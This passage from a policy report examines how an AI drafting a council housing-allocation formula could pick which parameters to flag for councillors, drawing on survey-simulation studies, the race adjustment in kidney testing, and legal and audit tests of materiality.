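An AI could first identify the losers and then work out what they have in common. It would run the formula under two options, mark every applicant who does worse under one than the other, and search the records for characteristics that predict who is marked. A decision tree, which repeatedly splits people by whichever characteristic best separates losers from the rest, would produce descriptions a councillor can read, such as "single, under 35 and in the city for less than two years". The same search on the A-level grades could have identified class size as a factor even if nobody had thought of private schools.

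Searching for groups that lose makes chance findings much more likely, because 20 yes-or-no characteristics combine into more than a million possible profiles. The AI should search one half of the records and report only groups that also lose in the other half. A person still has to judge whether each reported pattern matters, because some may not. For example, people whose applications arrived on a Tuesday might lose slightly more often because one clerk works that day, which is an issue to raise with the clerk rather than put to a vote.

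The AI can find only groups that the records describe, so it will miss carers if the form has no question about caring. More data would help, but it would put information about health, family and religion in one place. The search could also accidentally reveal sensitive facts, for example if the characteristics that best predict a loss together identify people who recently left prison.

The same search could help an official find the option whose losers are too scattered to notice or protest. The council should keep a record of every search, including the options the AI tried and dropped, and let someone outside the housing department read it.

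## Public contestation: whether people disagree about the choice

A rule that counts an unmarried couple as one household might affect only two of next year's 100 homes, and so would score close to zero on both outcome sensitivity and distributive impact. The council could still face an angry meeting about it, because people care how an authority defines a family as well as who gets a home. The AI needs the third test, public contestation, to flag a parameter like this.

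### Current disputes, disputed values and disputes nobody has had yet

Public contestation could mean that people dispute the parameter now, that they dispute the value behind it, or that they would dispute the parameter if they knew about it. An AI would flag quite different parameters depending on which meaning it used.

Current disputes are the easiest to find. In Northern Ireland, politicians argued about the exact number of "intimidation points", and a simple search would have found the argument. But nobody outside the council has seen the AI's draft formula, so nobody is disputing its 300 parameters, and an AI that looked only for current disputes would flag none of them.

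The AI could instead look for disputes about values. Residents are unlikely to have an opinion on three points a year in line 88 of the formula, but people have long argued about whether social housing should reward waiting or need, and the AI can connect the setting to that argument. However, it can connect almost any setting to a disputed value if it looks hard enough. It could, for example, treat the format of postcodes as a question about people with no fixed address. It can also overlook a real connection, as it might with the rule about part-years.

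Asking what people would dispute if they knew about it comes closest to the purpose of a flag, because the council is responsible for a choice whether or not residents have noticed it. This question covers new and obscure parameters, but nobody can observe a disagreement that hasn't happened, and an AI can imagine an objector to anything. The narrower question should be whether a substantial number of residents would want different options after reading a short account of the parameter, its defensible alternatives and who would gain under each. Current disputes and disputed values are evidence about the answer, but neither can settle it alone.

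### Race in the kidney equation

People can go a long time without disputing a parameter they would object to, as happened with race in American kidney testing. Doctors judge how well kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Researchers added race to the estimating equation in 1998 because it improved the estimate, according to Healio's *NKF-ASN task force completes race-eGFR project; 'more work ahead'* (2021). On average, Black people in the study data had better kidney function than estimates from their creatinine indicated, so the equation raised the result for every Black patient, by about 16% in a 2009 version.

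Doctors usually diagnose chronic kidney disease when the estimate stays below 60. A Black woman whose result would have been 55 without the multiplier got about 64, which is above that cutoff. If a clinic referred patients for a transplant at 20, a Black patient qualified only when her unadjusted result fell to about 17.

Healio's *After NKF/ASN task force report, CMS takes on equity issues* (2021) reports that the share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease doubled when Vishal Duggal, of the Veterans Affairs health system in Palo Alto, and colleagues left the race adjustment out of the equations. The change was greater for early disease than for advanced disease. These figures count diagnoses and don't measure harm. Some of the extra patients would have benefited from earlier treatment, while others would have received a diagnosis they didn't need, since the adjustment did correct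 an average error in the study data. Using the multiplier therefore meant judging which mistake was worse, and most patients didn't know that this judgment had been made.

Debate about removing race from kidney disease diagnosis began as early as 2017, according to Delgado, a co-chair of the task force that later examined it. In August 2021, the National Kidney Foundation and American Society of Nephrology's *Reassessing Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* (2021) credited medical students, residents and fellows (doctors still in training) with leading the call for change. On 23 September 2021, the American Society of Nephrology (2021) announced that the task force recommended a new equation without race.

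The debate therefore started 19 years after the parameter appeared, and the recommendation to remove it came after 23. The lag was shorter for most patients because laboratories were slow to start reporting the estimate. Healio reports that it took eight years for half of them to do so and 14 for almost all. Counting from 1998, half of the laboratories were reporting it by 2006, still 11 years before the debate.

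An AI searching for current disputes in 2006 would probably have found little, but it would have found more by searching for disputed values, because people had argued about treating race as a biological category long before anyone put it in this equation. It is harder to say how an informed public would have reacted in 1998, since opinion about race in medicine may have changed by 2021. But the parameter clearly deserved a flag without any prediction of public opinion, because it gave people different medical results according to race. An AI could apply a fixed rule of sending the decision-maker any parameter that uses a characteristic protected by equality law.

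The patients most affected would have found it hard to complain. They would have had to know that the equation included race, work out their results without it, and find out which treatments depended on the difference. Doctors in training could do all of that, and perhaps they were also less used to the equation than their teachers.

### Five ways to measure a dispute

Press coverage is the simplest measure to automate. *Measuring Issue Salience* (Epstein and Segal, 2000) proposed it as a way to tell which issues matter to political elites, using the US Supreme Court as an example. Researchers check whether a decision appeared on the front page of the *New York Times* the next day. About 15% of decisions do, according to *the language of newspaper coverage*. The method is easy to repeat and records what seemed important before anyone knew the consequences.

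This measure also depends on one newspaper's editors. *Case Salience and Media Coverage of Supreme Court Decisions*, by Collins and Cooper, gives the example of *Whren*, a 1996 ruling that police may stop a driver for a traffic offence even if they have another motive. Papers including the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Los Angeles Times* put it on the front page, but the *New York Times* apparently did not. Collins and Cooper instead count coverage anywhere in four newspapers. That helps with court cases because a computer can search for their names. A parameter rarely has a searchable name, and a reporter writing about a family's nine-year wait for a home is unlikely to mention the part-year rule.

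Consultation responses can be matched much more closely to individual rules. To use them, the AI needs a published draft, the comments on it and a way to link the two. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) did this for American federal regulation in *DOCKET*. They collected 42.3 million public comments from 2016 to 2026 and used language models to link the arguments in them to specific provisions. Provisions that drew any comments had an average of 7.8, but the median was two, so a few attracted most of the argument. The council's formula has no responses yet, but its AI could look at comments on similar rules elsewhere. Those comments would show only the views of the sort of people who answer consultations.

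Court cases can reveal a dispute over a parameter only if the records identify it, and often they won't, because people sue on grounds that the law recognises. A family that missed out on a home because a year of waiting earned only one point might have no legal case against that number, and so complain that the council failed to consult. A search of the judgments would find a dispute about consultation and miss the one about points. Suing also takes money, time and a lawyer, so parameters that harm poor people may produce fewer cases than parameters that inconvenience property developers.

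To measure party division, the AI needs recorded votes or published party positions. If 90% of one party's members support a rule and 30% of the other's do, the gap is 60 percentage points. This gap can mislead in both directions, because parties sometimes oppose a harmless proposal because of who made it, and they can agree on a rule that divides their own voters. Probably no party had a position on the kidney equation in 2006, since legislators didn't vote on it.

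Surveys are the most direct way to find out whether the public disagrees. They need a representative sample and a question that people can understand. The AI could score disagreement with the effective number of options from the football study, which is 2 for an even split between two answers. However, that score doesn't distinguish mild preferences from strong ones, and people often answer questions they had never thought about before the interview. Nobody will answer 300 questions about a points formula with much care, either.

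### When organised groups create the dispute

All five measures can also overstate disagreement. In an invented case, a residents' association wants the council to count local connection from 1 January instead of 1 April. The change would only swap two applicants near the bottom of the list, but the association persuades 3,000 people to send the same email, and a local paper reports the dispute. The date would then be the most contested parameter in the formula, as measured by press coverage and consultation responses.

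Spangher and colleagues note that the Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments in one 2017 proceeding on internet regulation, many of them from mass campaigns. The issue was not trivial, but the number of comments is a poor measure of how many separate objections people had. To deal with this, they group near-identical comments and analyse a representative of each group. The council could likewise treat the 3,000 emails as one objection and record separately how many people sent it. Grouping will work less well once campaigners have a language model reword every copy.

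American courts faced a version of this problem when they had to decide what "controversial" meant in environmental law. In 1971, federal guidelines called for an environmental impact statement on actions whose effects were "likely to be highly controversial". Regulations issued in 1978 made such controversy one sign of a significant effect, and the government dropped that criterion in 2020. In *Rucker v. Willis* (1973), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, required a substantial dispute about the size, nature or effect of the action, rather than just opposition to it. The judges reasoned that if opposition were enough, a likely lawsuit would trigger a statement even for an insignificant project, which would "surrender the determination to opponents". Most other courts adopted the same reading.

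The court's reading would exclude the emails about 1 January, because nobody disputes what the change does. It would also wrongly exclude the waiting-time weight, because residents can agree on its effects and still disagree about which result is right. The court's test suits uncertain facts, such as how much a project will pollute a river, but an AI that adopted it unchanged would miss disputes about values.

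The council could count an objection if it identified a defensible alternative and a conflict of values or interests that mattered to more than a handful of people, whether one person made it or 3,000 did. One letter from a disabled applicant about the waiting-time weight would meet this test, but the campaign about 1 January would not. A large number of objections would be a reason to examine a parameter but not to flag it. Germany's constitutional court has similarly held that controversy alone does not make a matter essential enough to require a decision by parliament.

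### Disputes that never start

Campaigns inflate some disputes, but the kidney equation had the opposite problem. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described this kind of problem in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). Researchers had been studying power by looking at who won contested government decisions. Bachrach and Baratz argued that people also exercise power by keeping issues off the agenda, for example through customs and procedures that limit public debate to safe questions. Someone who studied only open conflicts would conclude that nobody had lost when an issue was kept off the agenda. An AI has some of this power too, because it chooses which parameters to flag.

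Critics replied that a researcher can't observe a non-decision, and that anyone could claim conflict was being suppressed during any period of calm. The objection is fair, but it is weaker for parameters than for politics in general, because the council has a list of what the AI decided without asking and can rerun the formula to see who would have gained from another option. The council can still only guess whether those people would have objected.

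Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why people may stay quiet even when they know they are losing. Suppose a setting in a council's charging formula saves ten developers £8,000 a year each and costs 20,000 households £5 each. The households lose £100,000 in total, while the developers gain £80,000. Any one developer could justify spending £2,000 to defend the setting. No household would spend more than £5 to oppose it, and each would benefit from a successful campaign without joining, so the council would hear from the developers rather than the households.

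The American comments partly fit this picture. Spangher and colleagues found that industry focused 63% of its comments on economic costs, and law firms 67% of theirs on legal questions, while individuals spread theirs over many concerns. They link this to the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's argument that well-funded participants dominate by writing in the technical and legal terms that agencies have to address. A count of arguments on one provision will tend to favour whoever is organised enough to concentrate on it, though individuals may still have influence, since agencies did take up comments in substantial numbers.

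Silence should therefore lower a parameter's score only if the people the parameter disadvantages could have found out about it and had a practical way to complain. For the waiting-time weight, the AI might take a tenants' federation's silence as weak evidence of agreement, but it should infer nothing from the silence of people sleeping on the street, who are unlikely to have known about the weight or had a way to complain.

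### Asking a language model what people would think

The AI could try to fill these gaps by predicting what residents would say. Researchers mainly do this either by having a model simulate many individual respondents and adding up the answers, or by asking the model directly what percentage of a group would choose each answer.

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports a large test of the role-playing method. Pew, an American polling organisation, used the model Claude Opus 4.6 to build an AI "twin" of each person in its survey panel from detailed information about their background and opinions. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. The average error was 16.1 points for Republicans and 13.6 for Democrats (including people who lean towards each party), and 15.1 for Black adults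 and 12.5 for white adults. The twins often turned common opinions into near-universal ones. For example, 86% of the Democratic twins answered that billionaires were bad for the country, compared with 45% of real Democrats.

For deciding what to flag, the twins' loss of disagreement matters more than their average error. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 47% of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened with the human respondents. When asked whether China or the United States benefited more from trade between the two, 98% of the twins gave the answer China, compared with 42% of real adults, the rest of whom divided among several other answers. The effective number of options was more than three for the real public and barely more than one for the twins. An AI relying on its twins would have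 marked the question as uncontested.

The twins did better on abortion, where the effective number fell only from about 3.5 to 2.5, so a reader would still have seen a dispute. But a model can miss disagreement even on well-known divisive subjects. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) describes a test on 133 political survey questions in which the model gave nearly identical answers for every respondent on most questions about Gaza and Ukraine, and on how people voted in 2024.

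Pew Research Center acknowledges in its *Methodology* (2026) that asking for percentages directly works better, but it used twins to see where the model failed. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared direct estimates with role-playing on 84 policy questions, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Direct estimates were closer to the real distribution in 77% of cases. They slightly overstated the spread of opinion, while role-playing often produced the same answer every time. The average answer was still off by 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the errors were larger for conservatives.

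A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, did reasonably well at the same task. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo et al., 2026) found that it put about 14% of answers in the wrong place on 59 economic questions, compared with 27% for a guess that every answer was equally popular. When smaller models with ordinary chat training played members of different groups, they made the differences between those groups look roughly twice as large as they were. An AI could therefore invent a conflict between groups while missing the disagreement within each of them.

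The groups that models misrepresent vary with the country and the model. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 accurately represented the views of American Democrats and liberals on abortion, but poorly represented the views on capitalism of Chinese people with low incomes or no degree. A council is also unlikely to hear from people in these two groups in a consultation.

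### Questions that nobody has asked before

Most of these tests used questions that pollsters had already asked, sometimes many times, whereas the council's parameters are new and obscure. In Morris, Leff and Enns's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the twins came within about two points of real polls on presidential approval and voting for Congress, but were off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Larger models and more data didn't help. The three work with Verasight, a polling company with an interest in that result. Twins can also miss the effects of recent events. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), real approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while the twins' figure was 46% both times.

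The most relevant test for the council comes from Baltimore. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) registered predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for 22 questions before anyone had answered them in that year's survey. Most of the questions concerned local matters such as housing, transport and neighbourhood businesses. The model simulated 1,271 residents, using a profile and 258 earlier answers for each. The researchers then compared its ranking of the questions with the ranking from 1,161 real residents, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

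The model ranked the questions well by average answer (a correlation of 0.71 with the real answers) and very well by how city residents' answers differed from those of people in the surrounding county (0.88). It ranked them poorly by how much people disagreed, with a correlation of 0.31, too low to rule out chance. Two random halves of the real residents correlated at 0.92 on the same measure. Training the model on earlier surveys raised its correlation to about 0.44. For differences between conservatives and liberals, the model's correlation was 0.08, but the two halves of real residents correlated at only 0.35, because the questions rarely divided people by ideology.

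Whether to flag a choice depends more on the size of a disagreement than on its direction, and the model was weaker at estimating size as well. When Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by the size of the gap between groups, the correlation fell to 0.48 for city and county and to −0.05 for Black and white residents.

For the council, a correlation of 0.31 would mean that if the AI keeps the 150 parameters it considers most divisive, it keeps about 91 of the 150 that really are and discards the other 59. Choosing at random would keep 75. This estimate assumes that the scores follow a bell curve.

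GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 scored between 79% and 83% at predicting whether a group's answer would be above or below the national figure, where random guessing would score 50%. Imam's company sells a competing model, so he had no obvious reason to overstate their accuracy. But the models received the national result first. The council has no such figure for a parameter that nobody has asked about, and the overall split is what it most needs to know.

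### Predicting what people would think if they knew

Even a perfect imitation of a survey would show only what people think now, but the council needs to know how residents would react after learning what a parameter does. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested whether models can predict this kind of reaction, using data from 526 American voters who answered questions before and after a 2019 event where they received balanced information and discussed it. Five models simulated the same voters and received the briefing.

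On five questions about the opposing party, the real voters became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The voters simulated by GPT-5.1 became more hostile, by 0.50 points. Three other models moved in the right direction but five to seven times too far, and DeepSeek V3 hardly moved. The comparison is a little unfair, because the real voters had also met and talked. Hostility towards a party is also very different from an opinion about housing points. GPT-5.1 did better on policy, but it still moved in the wrong direction on 12 of 47 questions, which makes it a poor guide to what residents would say after reading a flag.

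Public comments offer a more practical test, because the people who write them have usually learned something about the rule. Spangher and colleagues had models write comments on 558 sets of proposed rules. Real commenters addressed 46% of the provisions, while the models addressed 78% to 99%. Of the provisions GPT-5 chose, 47% had drawn a human comment, hardly better than picking at random. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was more selective, and 71% of the provisions it chose had drawn one. The models were asked to give feedback, so asking them to predict which provisions people would comment on might produce better results. The models also tended to side with government or industry and to agree least with labour unions, whose arguments were mostly about safety.

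The same experiment suggests that a model is better used to list possible objections for a council officer to review. When GPT-5 wrote from the viewpoints of seven kinds of commenter, it produced about 60% of the arguments that real people had made, compared with 38% without those viewpoints. Most of what it wrote matched no real comment, but an officer can discard a far-fetched objection in a few seconds, and the list might include objections she would otherwise have missed.

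On this evidence, a model can't estimate hypothetical disagreement well enough to remove parameters from the council's list. Its worst errors make a divided public look united, which would leave political choices unflagged. It can reasonably add parameters if it names the people who might object, the alternative they would prefer and their reason. It should not attach an invented percentage of support, since councillors could mistake it for a poll. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) warns that people can misuse simulated publics to present synthetic opinion as real.

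Before relying on the AI's judgement that certain parameters are uncontested, the council should check that judgement with residents. It could pick 30 of these parameters at random and show each one, with its alternatives, to a small panel that includes people who rarely answer consultations. If none of the 30 divides the panel, the council can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of the remaining parameters would divide it. If several do, the council should stop using the AI's predictions to leave parameters out.

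## Tests that governments and professions already use

Ministers, judges, doctors and auditors faced versions of the council's problem long before AI. They deal with more decisions than their superiors or the people they serve could examine, so they have rules for which ones to refer upwards or disclose. The council could borrow some of the wording of these rules, and can learn from their failures.

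### Decisions that only a parliament can make

In Germany, parliament must make essential decisions itself rather than leave them to ministers or officials. The Federal Constitutional Court developed this doctrine in the 1970s. A decision counts as essential mainly when it matters for people's exercise of their basic rights.

In 1998 the court applied the test to spelling. Education ministers had agreed to teach reformed spelling in schools without passing a statute, and two parents in Schleswig-Holstein objected. The reform was very unpopular, but the court held that political controversy does not make a matter essential. It found little effect on basic rights, partly because the reform changed only about 0.5% of the vocabulary, apart from words that switched from "ß" to "ss". About ten weeks later, voters in Schleswig-Holstein rejected the reform in a referendum, but the state parliament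 overturned the result the following year. A test based on rights can therefore miss a choice that the public wants to make.

A 2017 ruling on medical school admissions is closer to the council's formula. Germany had far more applicants than places and reserved some places for those who had waited longest. The court held that the legislature must decide what kinds of criteria count, though it may let universities work out the details. By that reasoning, the councillors must decide whether waiting and disability both earn points. They might not have to decide how many points each earns, even though that number determines who gets the home.

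Under a similar rule in the European Union, lawmakers can let the European Commission fill in the details of a law but not decide its "essential elements". In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules for sea border patrols, including rules on intercepting boats and landing rescued people. The Council, which represents national governments, had adopted them as a supplement to an existing law. The court objected that the rules involved political choices between conflicting interests, a description close to this report's definition of a political choice. It also held that what counts as essential must rest on objective factors that judges can review, not just on lawmakers' opinion.

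Even a laboratory procedure can conflict with an essential element of a law. An EU law required energy labels to reflect a product's consumption during use, but the Commission's rules for vacuum cleaners called for testing them with an empty dust container. The manufacturer Dyson sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the rules in 2018, after the labels had been in shops for four years. Courts consider only the cases that someone brings, often long after the decision, so their rulings can't be used to estimate what share of technical choices these tests would flag.

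### The major questions doctrine

American courts apply a related test, the major questions doctrine, under which a federal agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to block a plan to reduce emissions by moving electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The dispute was partly about the meaning of "system of emission reduction", a phrase that most people would leave engineers to interpret.

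No numerical threshold or list defines a major question, so an agency may learn that it has decided one only when it loses in court. Supreme Court justices also disagree about when to use the major questions doctrine. When six of them struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, only three of the six relied on it.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, interprets the major questions doctrine as part of an effort to make government comprehensible to the people who oversee it. As agencies took on more technical problems, judges found their reasoning harder to follow. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during one case about emissions, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Referring major questions to Congress makes clear who is responsible for the answer. Caputo objects that it does not make Congress any better at dealing with technical problems,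 and that new problems may go unaddressed until a coalition agrees on specific wording.

Caputo would use AI to make complicated decisions easier to oversee. The AI could translate technical material and draw out the assumptions and trade-offs behind an agency's conclusions, so that courts, Congress and the public could examine them. On a major question, it would clarify the choice and leave Congress to make it. Flags have the same purpose and require the same judgment, because an AI has to work out which assumptions matter before it can draw out "the assumptions that matter for oversight."

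Caputo also proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which would require a formal process whenever updating an AI system amounts to amending the rule it applies. Suppose the council has its formula recalculated every year, and a newer model starts counting part-years of waiting. Under the trigger, that change would go to the councillors even though nobody had proposed a new policy. The process would have to be quicker than the one American agencies follow. Changing a single number, the limit on fine particles in the air, took three years and involved 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

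### Money thresholds and novel issues

The White House's budget office reviews "significant" rules before American agencies issue them. Under a 1993 executive order, a rule is significant if it has an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, interferes with another agency's work, materially changes benefits or grants, or raises "novel legal or policy issues".

Few rules meet the money threshold. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration's First Year with RegStats* counts about 2,300 final rules in 2025, of which 44 (about 2%) were economically significant, down from 129 the year before. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, reports in *A note on rule reviews at OMB* that the budget office conducted 449 reviews in 2025, 98 of them for economically significant rules. The 449 include proposed rules,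 so dividing by 2,300 would not give the share of final rules reviewed. But more than three quarters of the reviews concerned rules that were not economically significant, which suggests that the office selects many rules on the other grounds.

A fixed threshold also becomes stricter or looser without anyone deciding to change it. Because of inflation, $100 million in 1993 was worth about $220 million in 2025, so the same threshold now covers rules with much smaller economic effects. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* explains that President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in April 2023 to limit the number of reviews. It has since gone back to $100 million, the figure that Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) uses to count 345 economically significant rules in the government's current plans. Agencies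 estimate the effects of their own rules, so one that wanted to avoid scrutiny could estimate $95 million or split a rule in two. An AI that scored its own parameters against a numerical cut-off could avoid scrutiny in the same ways.

The American government also sorts its own AI systems. Caputo cites an inventory of 3,611 uses of AI, of which agencies classed 445 (12%) as "high-impact". A system that allocated housing would probably belong in that group, but the label would not help anyone find the weight the system gives to waiting time.

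British government departments can spend up to a limit without asking the Treasury, but they need its consent for anything "novel, contentious or repercussive", however small the sum. Official guidance for the trusts that run many of England's state schools defines these words. A transaction is novel if the trust has no experience of it or it is outside normal business. It is contentious if Parliament, the public or the media might criticise it, and repercussive if it is likely to put pressure on other trusts to do the same.

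The Treasury's test can catch a £5,000 payment that a money threshold would miss. Its weakness is that the department making the payment applies it. A department that has made an unusual kind of payment for years may no longer think of it as novel, and the Treasury might not find out until an audit.

### How a House of Lords committee selects one instrument in 11

British ministers make much of the country's detailed law through statutory instruments, using powers that Acts of Parliament give them. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) puts the total at about 3,500 a year, of which roughly 1,000 need Parliament's consideration. The committee examines every instrument that is subject to procedure in the House of Lords, usually about ten days after the government presents it. It draws some to the special attention of the House, describes others in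 an information paragraph, and lists the rest without comment.

Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *SLSC Terms of Reference* (2024) gives five grounds for special attention:

- the instrument is "politically or legally important" or raises policy issues likely to interest the House
- it may be inappropriate because circumstances have changed since Parliament passed the Act
- it may not fully achieve its objectives
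- the explanatory material is too thin for readers to understand its objective and how it will work
- the consultation seems inadequate

The committee can therefore flag an instrument because it cannot tell what the instrument will do. An AI should likewise flag a parameter whose effect it cannot explain, since that parameter might be harmless or might be the most political one in the formula.

The table combines three lists from the UK Parliament's records as of February 2026: *Drawn to the special attention of the House*, *Information paragraph provided by the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee* and *No comment by the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee*.

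| Committee's response | All instruments on record | Since 30 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Special attention | 462 (8%) | 84 (9%) |
| Information paragraph | 1,892 (32%) | 246 (28%) |
| No comment | 3,646 (61%) | At least 560 (63%) |

The UK Parliament's Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee has recently drawn special attention to about 53 instruments a year, or one in 11 of those it examined. It flagged most of them on its broadest ground, political or legal importance. *Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee (SLSC) draws the special attention of the House* lists 392 entries on that ground. An instrument can have more than one entry, so the ground applied to at most 85% of the 462 instruments flagged.

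The committee can identify a political choice in a single number. In April 2024 it drew attention to regulations that raised an earnings threshold in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, from £743 to £892 a month. Claimants who earn less than the threshold have to do more to look for better-paid work. The committee also called the benefits department to answer questions about the change. It did not comment on a new speed limit on the M621 motorway.

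The committee's selections are only advice, however. Parliament can accept or reject an instrument but cannot amend it, and as of 2020 the House of Commons had not annulled one since 1979. In September 2024 the committee drew attention to regulations that ended winter fuel payments for most pensioners, but the regulations still took effect. The government restored the payments to most pensioners the following year, after a long public row.

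The committee also depends on departments to explain what their instruments do. Local Government Lawyer's *Peers say system of impact assessments for Government legislation is "failing Parliament"* reports the committee's complaint that poor use of impact assessments limits scrutiny. In October 2025 the committee also raised the issue of poor explanatory material from the Home Office. The council would depend on its AI in the same way, because the system that chose the weights would also describe them.

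### What a patient would want to know

Doctors cannot mention every risk of a treatment, and British courts used to let the medical profession decide which ones to disclose. The Supreme Court changed this in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes. Diabetic mothers have a 9% to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, partly because severe harm to the baby was rare and partly because she thought women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy.

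The court held that a risk is material if "a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance" to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court refused to reduce materiality to a percentage, since a patient may care a great deal about a rare outcome.

The obstetrician kept quiet about the risk because she expected that disclosing it would change her patients' decisions, which was good evidence that the risk was material. The council could apply the same reasoning to its AI. If the AI predicts that councillors would change a setting once they understood it, that is a reason to flag the setting. The court also held that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or routinely collecting a signature on a consent form.

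In the later case of *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court left one part of the selection to doctors, namely which alternative treatments are reasonable. Suppose ten treatments exist, but the doctor, using professional judgement, considers only four reasonable for this patient. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement, the doctor need mention only those four.

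For the council, this division works for uncertain facts, since engineers can rule out a ramp that is too steep for a wheelchair. It works badly for values, because no profession has the expertise to rule out a waiting-time weight of four points a year. If the AI is allowed to decide which weights are reasonable, it can make much of the choice before the councillors see the flag.

Nobody can say what share of risks doctors disclose under *Montgomery*. Courts hear about undisclosed risks only after something has gone wrong, and hindsight makes those risks look more important than they did at the time.

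### Whether auditors' warnings became boilerplate

For most of the twentieth century, auditors gave investors a standard page stating whether a company's accounts had passed. Since about 2013 in Britain, and 2016 under international standards, auditors of listed companies have also had to describe the "key audit matters", which are the matters they judge most significant in the audit. They choose these from a longer list of issues already discussed with the company's board or audit committee. British reports described about four on average in the first year. American auditors have a similar duty and usually report one or two.

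The small number of warnings has not made them very useful to investors. *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) found no significant change in how investors reacted to the reports, or in audit quality. *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?* (Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson, 2023) also found that the new disclosures gave investors little new information, mainly because investors already knew about most of the risks from earlier company announcements.

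The British research suggests that even a specific, accurate warning adds little if its readers already know about the issue. This problem is different from boilerplate, meaning standard wording that could appear in any company's report. Many reports repeat the same topics every year, such as the value of goodwill or the timing of revenue, but the company may still have the same difficulty. A flag on the waiting-time weight might similarly add little for councillors who have argued about waiting for years, unless it also gives them a figure they haven't seen.

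A correct warning can also fail to change anything. In March 2017 KPMG approved the accounts of the construction company Carillion, and listed revenue from contracts and the value of goodwill as key matters in its audit report. In July Carillion announced an £845 million write-down on its contracts, and in January 2018 it collapsed. The report had identified the right subject but gave readers no reason to think the numbers were wrong.

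### How the tests compare

| Test | Criterion | Who applies it | What happens to unselected items |
|---|---|---|---|
| German essential matters | Importance for basic rights | Parliament, then the constitutional court | Ministers or officials decide |
| EU essential elements | Political choices between conflicting interests | EU lawmakers, then the courts | The Commission can fill in the details |
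| US major questions | Great economic or political significance | Courts | The agency decides if ordinary law allows it |
| US regulatory review | $100 million a year, a novel issue or certain other effects | Agencies and the budget office | The agency issues the rule without central review |
| UK Treasury consent | Novel, contentious or repercussive | The department spending the money | The department spends within its limit |
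| Lords committee | Political or legal importance, or any of four other grounds | A committee of peers | An information paragraph or a listing without comment |
| *Montgomery* | Significance to a reasonable patient | The doctor, then a court if there is a claim | The patient may never hear of the risk |
| Key audit matters | Most significance in the audit | The auditor | The company's board or audit committee may know, but investors don't |

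Several of these tests depend on what an outsider would care about. A doctor has to consider what would matter to a reasonable patient, and a department has to consider what would matter to Parliament and the press. The equivalent test for the housing formula would be whether a reasonable applicant who stood to lose from a setting would be likely to consider it significant. A man in a wheelchair would care about the weight given to waiting time, but hardly anyone would care about the format of postcodes. The rule on part-years also meets the test, as long as the applicant knows that it could keep him from getting a home.

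The government rules that list several grounds join them with "or", so meeting one ground is enough. The council should likewise treat any one of outcome sensitivity, distributive impact or public contestation as enough. Averaging the three scores would hide the rule on unmarried couples, which scores near zero on the first two.

The Treasury's word "repercussive" covers something that those three criteria don't. If 50 councils use the same AI and it suggests three points a year to all of them, it has in effect set a national housing policy that no council voted for. An AI working for one council would see only a local setting. Its developer, or a regulator with access to all 50 drafts, could see the pattern.

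### What 300 parameters in a few minutes would break

The human tests depend on somebody having time to think about each case. An American regulatory review typically takes about two and a half months. The Lords committee has ten members and five staff, according to the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Sixth Report*, and at its recent pace it would need more than six months for 300 instruments. The AI could apply the same wording to 300 parameters in minutes, but it would imitate the committee's judgement without the argument between members that produces it.

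Words like "contentious" and "essential" also get much of their meaning from past cases. A German official can read the spelling ruling, and a civil servant can ask a colleague what the Treasury objected to last year. The council has no record of earlier decisions about housing parameters, so the AI would have to guess what the councillors consider important. Language models are poor at predicting which questions divide the public, which makes that guess hard to trust. The council could start by asking councillors to sort 40 or 50 parameters from its existing scheme and explain their choices, then give the AI those examples along with the wording of the test.

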